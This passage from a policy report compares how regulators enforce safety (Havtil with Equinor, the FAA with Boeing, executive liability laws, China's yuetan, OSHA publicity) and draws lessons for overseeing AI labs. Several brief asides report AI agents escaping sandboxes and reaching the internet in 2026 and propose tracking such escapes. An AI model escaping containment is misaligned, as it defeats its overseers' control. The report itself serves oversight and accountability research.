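Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), mainly checks whether companies have good systems for managing their own risks, and relies on them to run those systems properly. Equinor (Statoil until 2018) is responsible for more than 70% of the country's petroleum activity, and the Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of the company.

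The Office of the Auditor General (2019), which reports to Norway's parliament, examined whether this approach had worked between 2013 and 2017. It carried out four case studies:

- Goliat, an oil platform run by the Italian company Eni
- Songa Endurance, a rig that lost control of a well while working for Equinor in 2016
- Mongstad, an Equinor refinery that had a cyber security incident in 2014 and a serious gas leak in 2016
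- Nyhamna, a Shell gas plant that had many incidents while the company was expanding it

The Auditor General concluded that Havtil's supervision had "limited impact" on how the companies in these cases handled safety. The report found that Havtil generally responded well to incidents and to workers' warnings. Havtil had more difficulty getting companies to act on what it found.

Equinor was using the Songa Endurance rig to close off part of an oil well on the Troll field. The safest plan used a plug deep inside the well, but planners on land replaced it with a set of valves to save about 12 hours. They didn't analyse the risk that the valves might open by accident. On 15 October 2016 the valves opened, and gas and seawater shot up through the drill floor, with the water reaching more than 50 metres up the derrick. The crew sealed the well in about a minute, but it took 11 days to stabilise.

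Havtil had investigated four earlier incidents with many of the same causes. The table follows the Office of the Auditor General's account.

| Incident | What Havtil asked of Equinor | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Snorre A, 2004 | Find the reasons for the breaches and carry out a plan | Havtil found similar problems on Gullfaks C six years later |
| Gullfaks C, May 2010 | Get an independent assessment of why the measures after earlier incidents hadn't worked, and make a new plan | Havtil closed the order in July 2012, after meetings at which Equinor presented its work |
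| Gullfaks B, December 2010 | No order, but an open letter to the executive vice president in charge of the Norwegian shelf | A gas leak at Heimdal 17 months later had several of the same causes |
| Heimdal, May 2012 | Work out why the earlier measures had failed there, and make them work | Havtil closed the order in May 2013, because Equinor said the measures had been effective |
| Songa Endurance, October 2016 | Work out why the earlier measures had failed in the Troll drilling organisation | Havtil inspected the rig in September 2017 and reported four more breaches |

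Poor planning and a poor understanding of risk contributed to all five incidents. In several, changes of plan were also badly managed or staff lacked the right expertise. The 2010 letter went to someone with power over Equinor's operations, but it doesn't seem to have prevented the next incident.

Havtil defended itself and Equinor, telling the auditors that these causes are typical of incidents in which a company loses control of a well, and that any investigation will find faults of this kind. It also pointed out that Equinor carries out a great many well operations without trouble, and that such incidents had become less of a problem between 2004 and 2017.

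This objection is fair, because "poor planning" can cover very different mistakes. We had the same difficulty deciding whether OpenAI's escapes had a common cause. A company that does most of the drilling in Norway will also have most of the accidents. But in three of its orders, Havtil asked Equinor why its earlier improvements had not worked, so Havtil must have thought at the time that the incidents had something in common. It closed two of those orders before it had good evidence that Equinor had found the answer.

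### Fixes that companies reported but hadn't made

The Auditor General also criticised Havtil for relying too heavily on meetings and written statements. At Mongstad and Goliat, companies told Havtil in writing that they had corrected breaches when they hadn't.

At Mongstad, pipes were rusting under their insulation. This caused a powerful steam leak in November 2012 that could have killed four people. Equinor wrote to Havtil the following April explaining what it was doing about the problem, but didn't mention that it had cut the maintenance programme in 2010, 2011 and 2012 for financial reasons. Havtil closed its investigation that September, referring to the letter.

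Equinor's own strategy required it to inspect or maintain every pipe at risk by 2014, but it had done only 45% of this work by October 2016. That month an operator turned a valve on a badly rusted pipe and it broke off, releasing hydrogen-rich gas. Havtil had audited maintenance at the refinery in January, when it already knew about the backlog and the frequent leaks, but it had looked at the management system without checking the pipes. Trade unions told the auditors that staff had been warning managers about the corrosion for years.

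At Goliat, Havtil repeatedly found poor control of ignition sources (equipment that could ignite leaking gas). In January 2016 it allowed Eni to start production on condition that the company finished specific work first. Eni and Equinor, which owned part of the field, described their progress at a meeting. Havtil didn't ask for documents or check the platform. Equinor's review of Goliat had concluded that much of the work remained, but Havtil never asked for the report.

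In autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system, inspectors found that the ignition problem was still there. Havtil ordered Eni to stop production, and this time it checked the repairs before letting the company restart. This was the only time Havtil suspended operations between 2013 and 2017, and Havtil had never used its powers to impose fines.

Havtil also called Equinor's management to a meeting about cyber security in November 2016, two years after the incident at Mongstad. It then carried out an audit, but the Auditor General found that Havtil's work on the company's cyber security had little effect.

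### The minister's reply and what Havtil changed

Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible for Havtil, replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent Havtil's work as a whole. She defended supervision through dialogue and trust. She argued that because Havtil seldom used sanctions, it could send a much stronger signal when it no longer trusted a company. But she accepted that Havtil might need to use sanctions more clearly and check more often that companies had carried out its orders.

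The Auditor General answered that the office had deliberately chosen sites that needed close attention, and that Havtil had supervised them more closely than usual. The minister is right that we can't judge from four difficult cases how often supervision failed across the industry. But supervision matters most when the regulator is already worried, and these cases show how it worked then.

Havtil had started to check more before the report came out. In January 2018 its inspectors went back to Mongstad to see what Equinor had done about the rust. The company had carried out or planned three to four times as much surface maintenance as in an average earlier year. Equinor's managers told the auditors that the return visit was appropriate, but they worried that closer supervision could make it less clear who was in charge of the plant.

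In later inspections, inspectors also compared new findings with old ones. In September 2020, they found five breaches at Equinor's gas plant at Melkøya in northern Norway, three of which Havtil had raised in 2017, according to EnergyWatch's *Norway's oil safety authority warned Equinor before fire*. A major fire closed the plant a few days later. It started in the air intake of a gas turbine, so the three repeated breaches, which included poor emergency lighting, probably didn't cause it, but they show that Equinor had left known problems unfixed for three years.

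That December, Havtil (2020) ordered Equinor to check whether it was giving employees a proper say in safety across its Norwegian operations. Havtil had accepted the company's corrections after each of several earlier audits, and concluded that they hadn't solved the problem only when it looked at the audits together. An audit by Havtil (2021) again found inadequate staffing and expertise, and weak follow-up.

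At least one of Equinor's reports to the regulator has still been unreliable. In March 2023 the company told Havtil that it had met two requirements of an order about alarms on the Martin Linge platform, and promised to end a temporary exemption from its alarm requirements that year. Inspectors returned in March 2026 and found that Equinor had not dealt with the problem as it had said, according to Havtil (2026). The company had extended the exemption five times, and the control room still had more alarms than operators could respond to in time. Havtil issued a new order in June, with a final deadline of 31 December.

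This case suggests that Havtil did change, because inspectors went back to check whether an old promise had been kept. But they took three years to do so, and operators worked with an unsafe alarm system in the meantime.

### A second agency calls in Equinor

Norway's environment agency separately encountered the same problem. After inspectors found violations at many of Equinor's sites, the agency called the company's top management, apparently in late 2019, to a meeting the following January. The agency's head of inspections, Bjørn Bjørnstad, said the violations raised questions about the leadership of the whole company, not just individual installations, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Alarms ring over Equinor pollution*.

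The violations included chemical spills from the Troll B platform. The agency had sent a warning about the platform in 2017, and Equinor could not show that it had done anything since. Equinor had also promised to correct an emergency plan for the Snøhvit gas field by 1 January 2019, but inspectors came back six months later and found that it had not.

The agency prepared well before calling in senior managers. It had evidence from several sites, including specific promises the company had broken, and it asked the managers what they were doing about the pattern. Equinor said it did follow up on inspections and hoped for a better dialogue about what the agency wanted. Neither side appears to have published what the managers promised in January, or whether violations became less common afterwards. The later problems at Melkøya and Martin Linge concern a different regulator, so they don't show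 whether the meeting improved Equinor's environmental record.

### Did the production cap make the difference?

Boeing seems to have kept its promises better than Equinor did, though the public evidence is thin. The FAA's production cap is an obvious explanation, because it made Boeing's future income depend on satisfying the agency.

Boeing's own history offers some support for this. In 2015 it settled several FAA cases by paying $12 million and promising to improve its compliance over five years, with up to $24 million more to pay if it fell short. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of this because Boeing had missed some of its targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority. Boeing had therefore already made the FAA a similar promise, backed by a fine instead of a cap, and had not fully kept it.

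Managers might have been more attentive the second time because of the amounts of money involved. If airlines pay around $50 million for a 737 MAX after discounts, moving from 38 to 42 planes a month would bring Boeing roughly $200 million more in monthly revenue. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about 6% of the price of one plane, for safety violations, some of them connected with the door plug.

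But Boeing faced other pressures in 2024. Federal prosecutors said in May that it had broken an agreement that had protected it from prosecution over the two crashes, although they eventually dropped the case. Airlines were angry about late deliveries. Boeing also needed the FAA to certify two new versions of the 737 MAX, and the FAA (2026) approved one of them in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. A new chief executive had good reason to show that he was different from his predecessor. Any of these pressures might have led Boeing to improve its factory without a cap, and much of the early work took place when Boeing couldn't have reached the cap of 38 planes a month anyway.

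A difference in legal powers can't explain what happened in Norway, because Havtil could stop production, which is a stronger measure than a cap. It also had a hold point at Goliat, since Eni couldn't start without its consent. But Havtil gave that consent based on a presentation. It later stopped production and inspected the repairs before the restart, which gave it much better grounds for believing Eni.

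I think the inspections therefore matter at least as much as the cap. The two also reinforce each other, because a regulator that has to decide whether to lift a restriction has a reason to collect evidence, and the company has a reason to provide it. When Havtil closed an order, Equinor kept working as before whether or not it had actually fixed the problem, so a mistake was easy to miss.

Boeing also knew more precisely than Equinor did what the regulator would measure. Equinor complained that Havtil's orders were so general that it was hard to tell which steps to take. The complaint has some merit, because an order to find out why earlier improvements failed can produce a thoughtful report and a new training course without changing how anyone plans a well.

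Such measures are easier to set for a factory. Boeing builds dozens of similar planes a month, so a rise in defects shows up quickly, whereas a drilling company may go years between serious incidents even if its planning is poor. AI labs are more like Boeing because they run very large numbers of agents. They could track how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox, how long staff take to notice, and how many known weaknesses remain unfixed.

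The main reason to be cautious about Boeing's apparent success is that it is recent. The pattern at Equinor took 12 years to emerge, and in that time Havtil twice concluded that the company had done what Havtil asked. Less than three years have passed since Boeing's door-plug accident, and for most of that time Boeing was building fewer planes than it wanted to, with extra inspectors in its factories. The evidence would be stronger if defects stayed low at 52 planes a month, after some of those inspectors had left.

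## Does making executives personally liable improve safety?

The nuclear, aviation and oil regulators put most of their pressure on companies and left boards to decide what happened to the people in charge. Boeing's chief executive left within a year of the door-plug accident, while TEPCO's president took a pay cut and stayed. Under some laws, a person identified in advance must instead answer for failures. British banks, airlines and South Korean employers all work under such laws, with very different penalties. A British banker usually risks a fine or a ban, while a South Korean chief executive can go to prison.

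### A named manager for each part of a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior British bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and to insurers by the end of 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. It runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks at how firms treat their customers.

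The regime lists senior jobs, called functions, that nobody can take without a regulator's approval. They include chief executive, head of finance, head of operations and technology, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, perhaps in some cases because they expected a refusal.

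Each senior manager at a bank has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they answer for. The bank must also assign someone to certain duties, such as making sure that whistleblowing works, and map who is responsible for what. A regulator can therefore spot a gap in responsibility before anything goes wrong. PRA supervisors increasingly ask banks to name a senior manager to deal with each risk they raise, much as a corrective action plan names an owner for each change.

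If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area. The regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that job could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but it repealed that rule before it took effect. The usual penalties are fines and bans. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence that carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody appears to have stood trial for it.

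A case at the bank TSB helps show what "reasonable steps" means. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many had trouble using their accounts for weeks. A supplier in the same banking group had told TSB that it was ready to run the system. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check the supplier's claim. He was responsible for making sure that someone had tested it, even though he had not built the faulty system. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

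### Aviation's test of who controls the money

European rules require airlines and aircraft maintenance companies to appoint an accountable manager, usually the chief executive. This person must have the authority to ensure that the company can pay for and carry out everything the safety rules require. If a maintenance company proposes someone other than the chief executive, under official guidance the regulator should check that the person has direct access to the chief executive and a sufficient budget. The accountable manager signs a statement that the company will follow its own approved manual at all times, and any successor must sign it too.

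In the United States, the equivalent "accountable executive" must control staffing as well as money. The FAA extended this requirement from airlines to aircraft manufacturers in 2024.

The financial test stops a company from making a safety director its accountable manager if that director has to ask someone else for funds. If inspectors find that a maintenance company has too few engineers on its night shift, the accountable manager can't reply that the finance department refused to pay for more, because he or she could have overruled it.

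The rules don't create a special crime for accountable managers, and the regulator's main sanction is to limit or suspend the company's approval. I know of no study that isolates the effect of accountable managers on accidents. Such a study would be hard to do, because every comparable airline in Europe has one and flying has become safer for many other reasons.

AI labs would need a slightly different test because safety depends partly on computing power. A head of safety who controls his team's salaries but can't take chips away from a training run would not qualify.

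### Prison after a death at work

South Korea's older safety law punished whoever broke the rules. Companies usually delegated safety to a director, a site manager or a factory manager, so the chief executive often escaped punishment, as Kim (2024) explains in a Korean construction management journal.

The Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect on 27 January 2022, puts duties directly on the person who runs the company. According to KLRI's English translation, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), the executive must run a safety system with enough staff and money, correct problems when the government orders it, and take steps to stop accidents from recurring. If an executive fails to fix the cause of one death, that failure can therefore become part of the case about a later death.

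If a worker dies because the executive neglected these duties, the sentence is at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $680,000). A second offence within five years of a final conviction can increase the punishment by half. The Act at first covered companies with 50 or more employees, and since January 2024 it has covered those with five or more. The Supreme Court of Korea (2026) rejected one company's argument that the Act didn't apply to it because the factory where the accident happened had fewer than 50 workers.

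Prosecutors must prove more than a worker's death to win a conviction under the Act. In January 2022, two days after the Act took effect, a landslide killed three workers at a site run by Sampyo Industry. Prosecutors sought four years in prison for the chairman of its parent group, but a court acquitted him, the company and its former chief executive, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Sampyo Group chairman acquitted in 1st workplace disaster law case* (2026).

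The heaviest sentence so far followed a fire that killed 23 people at a lithium battery factory in June 2024. Prosecutors said the company, Aricell, had stored its batteries badly and neglected fire drills. The courts found its chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, guilty of failing to assess the risks and prepare procedures to prevent serious accidents, according to UA.News' *Supreme Court upholds four-year sentence for Aricell CEO*. A district court sentenced him to 15 years. The appeals court cut this to four, partly because the company had settled with the families and partly because safety rules did not require an emergency exit on every floor. The Supreme Court upheld the shorter sentence in October 2026, according to Prokerala's *Deadly plant fire* (2026).

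Most convicted executives in South Korea don't go to prison. The Ministry of Employment and Labor's *2025년 하반기 중대산업재해 발생 사실 공표* (2026), published in March, lists workplaces with final convictions. One executive on the list received a prison term, 22 received suspended sentences and another received a suspended sentence with a fine. The country's president has complained that most cases end this way, and his justice minister blames the lack of sentencing guidelines (Bizhankook's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines*). Repeated failures can bring harsher treatment. In 2024 a court sentenced the former head of the shipbuilder Samkang S&C to two years after a third worker died there in less than a year.

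### What managers say about it

The PRA asked a sample of 140 banks and insurers about the Senior Managers Regime. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In an internal survey, about 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* objected that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms under the regime. A balanced sample of 120 firms can represent 1,500 quite well, so the sample size worries me less than the fact that these managers were answering the PRA, which approves their appointments. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

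In a 2016 survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, 58% of employees agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019 the figure was 66%, though the mix of banks in the survey had also changed. This is better evidence because staff had less reason to praise the regime.

Australia introduced similar rules, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its large banks in July 2018 and smaller ones a year later. Banks had to register "accountable persons", define each person's responsibilities and defer part of their bonuses. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) studied the effects with a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. It found that the rules made senior executives feel more accountable, which encouraged slower and more careful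 thinking about risk. According to Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR*, interviewees also said that clearer responsibilities helped get decisions made and problems resolved.

In early findings from the research, Sheedy reported that people who felt more accountable did not suffer excessive stress at work. Stress was associated with a poor risk culture, in which executives saw a gap between what the organisation said and what it did.

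The study gives a plausible account of how personal accountability might work, but it can't show that banks had fewer failures. Registered executives felt the most accountable, but one would expect that of people in senior jobs even without the new rules. Sheedy's slides describe the interviewees as risk, compliance and assurance executives, who may value accountability rules more than a head of lending would.

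The clarity may not have extended far below senior management. Australia's banking regulator later surveyed about 165,000 employees at 18 banks and other deposit-takers, according to Mallesons' *Bank risk culture misalignment between perceptions and actual risk management capability*. Guerdon Associates' *APRA* reported that in some of them, only about half of respondents understood how the business, the risk team and internal audit divided their roles, and that some employees seemed unaware that accountability statements existed.

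### Enforcement, pay and deaths

Records of what regulators and companies did are less favourable than the surveys. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and 16 of these were still open at the end of that period. Most of the cases it had concluded were about older rules. Banks and insurers must also tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, they reported 16 cases involving senior managers, or one for every 490 senior posts. The PRA called this number "modest".

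The small number of cases could mean that senior managers behaved well, or that firms preferred to let people leave quietly rather than issue a formal warning that they would have to report. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but other pay rules already required this, and the PRA found no sign that the regime had led to more cuts.

Australia's regulator had taken no enforcement action under its banking misconduct rules by early 2021, according to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*. Boards sometimes acted on their own. Westpac's chief executive and chairman both left after a money-laundering scandal, though angry investors had also been pressing for change.

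The British government now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms (*Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*). The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) still says the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer. That may be true, but banks have also had to hold more capital since the financial crisis, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

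Deaths at work are easier to count than bad decisions in banks, so South Korea offers a better test. In 2023, the Act's second year, deaths in the accidents that the ministry investigates fell 7.1%, from 644 to 598. Kim (2024), a newspaper reporter, noted that the government did not credit the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the country's rate of fatal accidents had already fallen from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, before the Act took effect. The 2023 fall could have been a continuation of that trend.

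Builders also had less work in 2023, when they started about 24% fewer construction projects than the year before, Bizhankook reported. At the 20 largest builders, which the Act covered from the beginning, 33 workers died in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to a press report reproduced by the law firm Daeryun. Counts this small can change by several deaths through chance, but they show no clear improvement.

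Park, Woo and Lee addressed some of these problems in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine by comparing companies that the Act covered with smaller ones that it did not yet cover. They used national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023. An economic slump that reduced deaths equally in both groups would not affect the comparison, so any extra fall among the covered companies may be due to the law. They found no statistically significant nationwide reduction in injuries or deaths.

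The rate of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction. I wouldn't make much of this, because many such diseases take years to develop and the law had been in force for only two years. When researchers examine several outcomes across several industries, one result can also look significant by chance.

The study may have missed a real effect. Smaller companies knew the Act would reach them in 2024 and may have prepared early, which would make the two groups look more alike. Executives also had little experience of the law at the time of the study, since courts only began convicting people under it in April 2023. So the evidence doesn't show that the threat of prison has saved lives in South Korea, though a modest effect is still possible.

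### Delegated blame and defensive paperwork

If a company can choose who is liable, it may choose someone expendable. Park's *Most Provisions of the Serious Accident Punishment Act Agreed Upon* reported that South Korean politicians argued about this when they drafted the Act, because its wording allowed either the chief executive or a safety director to be responsible. An AI lab could likewise appoint a chief safety officer, call her accountable and refuse her requests for staff.

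Aviation's financial test answers this objection well, because an officer without a budget can't hold the post. The British regime accepts that managers have to delegate, but requires them to choose suitable people and supervise them. It also holds several managers responsible at once, each for their own area. A chief executive could be held to account for refusing to fund a monitoring system even if the head of technology was responsible for running it.

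Firms may also respond by producing documents for a future trial, which takes safety managers' time away from the factory floor. In Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*, published about a month after the South Korean law took effect, safety managers said they were preparing papers to protect their chief executives. One complained about the number of inspections from headquarters, clients and government bodies.

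Some of that paperwork is useful, though. A chief executive who signs a risk assessment will find it harder to deny knowing about the risk later, and Aricell's chief executive went to prison partly because his company had not done one. British firms told the PRA that the regime had led to better handovers between senior staff. But paperwork becomes dangerous when a court or regulator accepts it as proof of safety. Equinor's letters about the Mongstad refinery would have looked good on file even though the pipes were still rusting.

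*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to model employers and workers. It finds that increasing an executive's liability does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the effect also depends on how much control the executive has over workers. This matters for AI labs, whose managers can give orders to engineers but can't rely on AI agents to obey. Liability might still encourage managers to slow down or build better controls, but only if they have controls that work or are willing to stop without them.

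### Just culture, and whether it survives liability at the top

Safety depends on people reporting their own mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. To encourage reporting, aviation uses "just culture", which a 2014 EU regulation defines as one where employers and authorities don't punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but don't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations.

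The psychologist James Reason suggested telling these apart by asking whether a similar person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If an engineer misreads a confusing setting and leaves a test agent connected to the internet, her colleagues might well have done the same. If, after two warnings, she switches off the monitoring to meet a deadline, most of them would not have.

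Denmark's experience suggests that people report many more safety problems when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and gave those who used it protection from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase doesn't show that accidents were prevented, but reporting gives others a chance to fix problems that only the controller would have known about.

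In principle, limiting liability to executives is compatible with encouraging engineers to report mistakes. An engineer who reports one doesn't risk prosecution, and the executive who does has the power to fix the system. But that executive may also control the engineer's promotion, and now has a personal reason not to want the report in writing. If a warning would prove that the chief executive knew about a danger, his lawyers may prefer that it never reach him. In May 2026, news of OpenAI's agents and their message board failed to reach the right people even without any such incentive.

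The law can partly counter this by asking what a manager ought to have known, so that ignorance brings no advantage. It can also punish managers who interfere with reporting. In 2018, in an early case under the Senior Managers Regime, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a new recruit. In this case, personal liability helped to protect people who report problems.

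In practice, liability usually extends below the top executives. After the Aricell fire, Park Soon-kwan was sentenced to four years in prison. His son, a general manager, was sentenced to seven, mainly for professional negligence and breaches of the older safety law. An engineer who read about that case might hesitate to admit a mistake.

British banking rules also apply to ordinary staff. When certain employees change jobs, the new bank must ask for a reference covering their conduct over the previous six years. Firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and the PRA wondered whether some references were "unnecessarily punitive". A single honest error could make it harder for someone to change jobs for years. In Australia's survey, only 68% of respondents gave a favourable answer about employees admitting mistakes, but without an earlier figure we can't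 tell whether the accountability rules made this better or worse.

I think executives can be held personally liable without discouraging honest reporting, but only if the law separately protects the employees below them. European aviation has both an accountable manager and a rule protecting people who report safety problems. South Korea relies mostly on the threat of liability, which may be one reason why chief executives' staff there spend so much time on defensive paperwork.

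### Reasonable steps when an AI system acts

British regulators are already considering how a manager can be responsible for decisions that an AI system makes. The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change banking, insurance and other financial services for consumers by 2030. It published his report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. The review drew on responses from firms and consumer groups and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

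Mills concluded that the existing framework, including the Senior Managers Regime, was still sound but under strain (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). None of the respondents wanted to change the accountability model (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). Many of them were firms that the regime covers, so this may partly reflect a wish to avoid new rules. The FCA planned a guide to good and poor practice but no separate AI rulebook (Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026).

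The review describes five levels of AI autonomy, each named for the human's role. At the first three, the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, and the regime works much as before because AI is supporting a person's decision. At the last two, the human is an approver of actions the AI has prepared, or just an observer, and "meaningful human control" becomes harder to show, according to Curvestone, a software vendor. The manager is still accountable, but the review leaves open what "reasonable steps" would mean for a manager in that position, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

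Suppose a bank's AI agent moves customers' savings between accounts to earn more interest, and one weekend it moves 4,000 people's money into accounts they can't withdraw from. No employee approved the transfers. A regulator could ask whether the responsible manager limited what the agent could move without approval, had it tested on unusual cases, arranged for an alarm, and made sure that someone could stop it on a Saturday. The regulator could also ask what she did about earlier complaints, but it can't sensibly ask whether she checked each transfer.

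She might answer that the company that built the model had vouched for it. The TSB case suggests that this wouldn't be enough, since Abarca had also relied on a supplier's assurance. But a bank may struggle to check a model whose workings it can't inspect. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* lists this opacity as one source of the strain. A reasonable step might be to give the agent less to do if nobody can explain how it will behave.

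An AI lab can't avoid the problem so easily, because it needs to run new agents to find out what they do. A court or regulator would have to allow for some surprises, but it could allow for fewer after each incident, since what a manager can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on what has already gone wrong. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, its head of research might have argued that nobody had foreseen it. By 20 September, after the Hugging Face incident and a public promise of better controls, they would have had to explain why the training run continued for two hours without being halted automatically. Under the British banking test, a good answer would need evidence from before the escape, such as a request for an automatic stop, its budget and the results of testing it.

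## Do summonses, publicity and penalties reduce violations?

South Korea's threat to imprison executives has not clearly reduced deaths at work. Researchers have also studied milder measures. In China, they compared cities whose leaders the government had summoned with similar cities nearby. In the United States, they studied whether safety changed in the area around a workplace that the regulator had publicly criticised, and whether inspections work without fines.

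### How a yuetan works

A yuetan, roughly "arranged talk", is a meeting at which a Chinese authority makes officials or company leaders answer for a failure. The authority doesn't need a court order to call one. China's environment ministry formally adopted the method in May 2014 for local governments that neglected their environmental duties.

The ministry meets the responsible officials in public, warns them, and tells them which problems to correct. The local government then submits a corrective action plan, and the ministry presses it to carry the plan out, according to *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China’s Environmental Interview System* (2021). Mayors have good reason to take this seriously because more senior officials decide whether to promote them.

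Journalists soon noticed that the air cleared after these meetings. Dialogue Earth's *Mayors try to improve air quality following summons to Beijing* compared the effect to "APEC blue", a sarcastic name for the unusually clear skies over Beijing while it hosted a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Those skies didn't stay blue after the summit, and the main doubt about yuetan is likewise whether its effects last.

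### Cleaner air for a few weeks

The 2021 study covers 48 cases between 2014 and 2020 in which the ministry called in a city's leaders, 37 of them over air pollution. For each case, the researchers chose a nearby comparison city whose air quality had followed the most similar course over the previous six months. They measured several pollutants, including PM2.5 (particles small enough to get deep into the lungs).

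Over four weeks, PM2.5 fell by 42.5 micrograms per cubic metre in the cities that the ministry had summoned, and hardly changed in the comparison cities. The drop was larger than China's limit for a city's annual average, which is 35 micrograms.

The reported improvement in air quality is probably too big to be true. Because officials need time to act after the meeting, the researchers looked for the day, up to ten days later, when each city's air began to improve, and compared the weeks before and after that day. But air pollution goes up and down with the wind, so a search over 11 days will find an improvement in most cities, even if the mayor has done nothing. The researchers don't appear to have searched for a favourable day in the comparison cities, so the comparison doesn't solve this problem.

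They also followed the 48 cases over 119 days with a different model and estimated an immediate fall of 3.4 micrograms. They assumed that some of each day's pollution lingers into the next, so the fall would build up to about 9 micrograms. I find this more believable, although the model leaves out the comparison cities.

Neither estimate shows that the improvement lasted. *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China's Environmental Interview System* reports no statistically significant change in any pollutant between the 26 weeks before and the 26 weeks after. Its text describes the estimates as small reductions, but its table shows PM2.5 slightly higher afterwards. The researchers concluded that local governments took emergency measures and didn't keep them up. Five of the 48 cases were cities that the ministry called in a second time over air pollution, which supports this conclusion.

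PM2.5 fell about as much in cities called in over other environmental problems (37 micrograms) as in cities called in over air pollution (41 micrograms). Perhaps any reprimand makes a mayor tackle the pollution that Beijing measures daily. But the two falls would also be similar if much of each came from how the researchers chose their dates. An earlier study by Shi, Chen and Guo (2017) found a significant effect only where the meeting was about air pollution.

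Some local governments may also have faked their readings. To check this, the researchers removed readings just below 100 on the air quality index, where slightly understating pollution would make a bad day officially good. The improvement remained, but the test would miss a city that understated its pollution by larger amounts.

Central government inspections seem to have had a longer-lasting effect than meetings. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the first round of inspections reduced pollution in the cities of the inspected provinces. Some of the improvement lasted afterwards, mainly for larger particles and sulphur dioxide. The two studies used different cities and methods, so the comparison is rough.

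An AI lab can also easily produce a short-lived improvement. Fewer agents can escape while a lab pauses training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August, even if the lab fixes nothing during the pause. A regulator would need to check for escapes again several months after training resumed.

### Has China used yuetan with AI companies?

Chinese regulators also hold these meetings with companies, including at least one in the AI industry. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, called in Nvidia over suspected security flaws in its H20 AI chips. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "back doors" that would let someone control them remotely.

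In September 2026 the CAC sent officials to the offices of the Chinese AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Anthropic had alleged that both labs were passing their customers' conversations to Claude and training their own models on its answers. Beijing feared that sensitive military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

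Unlike in a typical yuetan, officials went to the companies for these interviews, to find out what had happened rather than to deliver a warning. The interviews also concerned data security, not agents escaping control. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC's investigation didn't focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic had accused it of misusing Claude on a larger scale. Neither the CAC nor the labs appear to have announced any changes as a result.

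The CAC has also been running a campaign against the misuse of AI since April 2026. It removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents in the first phase, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September the CAC had acted against another 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts. Neither report mentions meetings with executives. The figures cover only what officials did, so they don't show whether the companies now break fewer rules.

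### A press release about the workplace next door

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in much of the United States. In May 2009, its regional offices began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA told its staff about these cutoffs but not the public.

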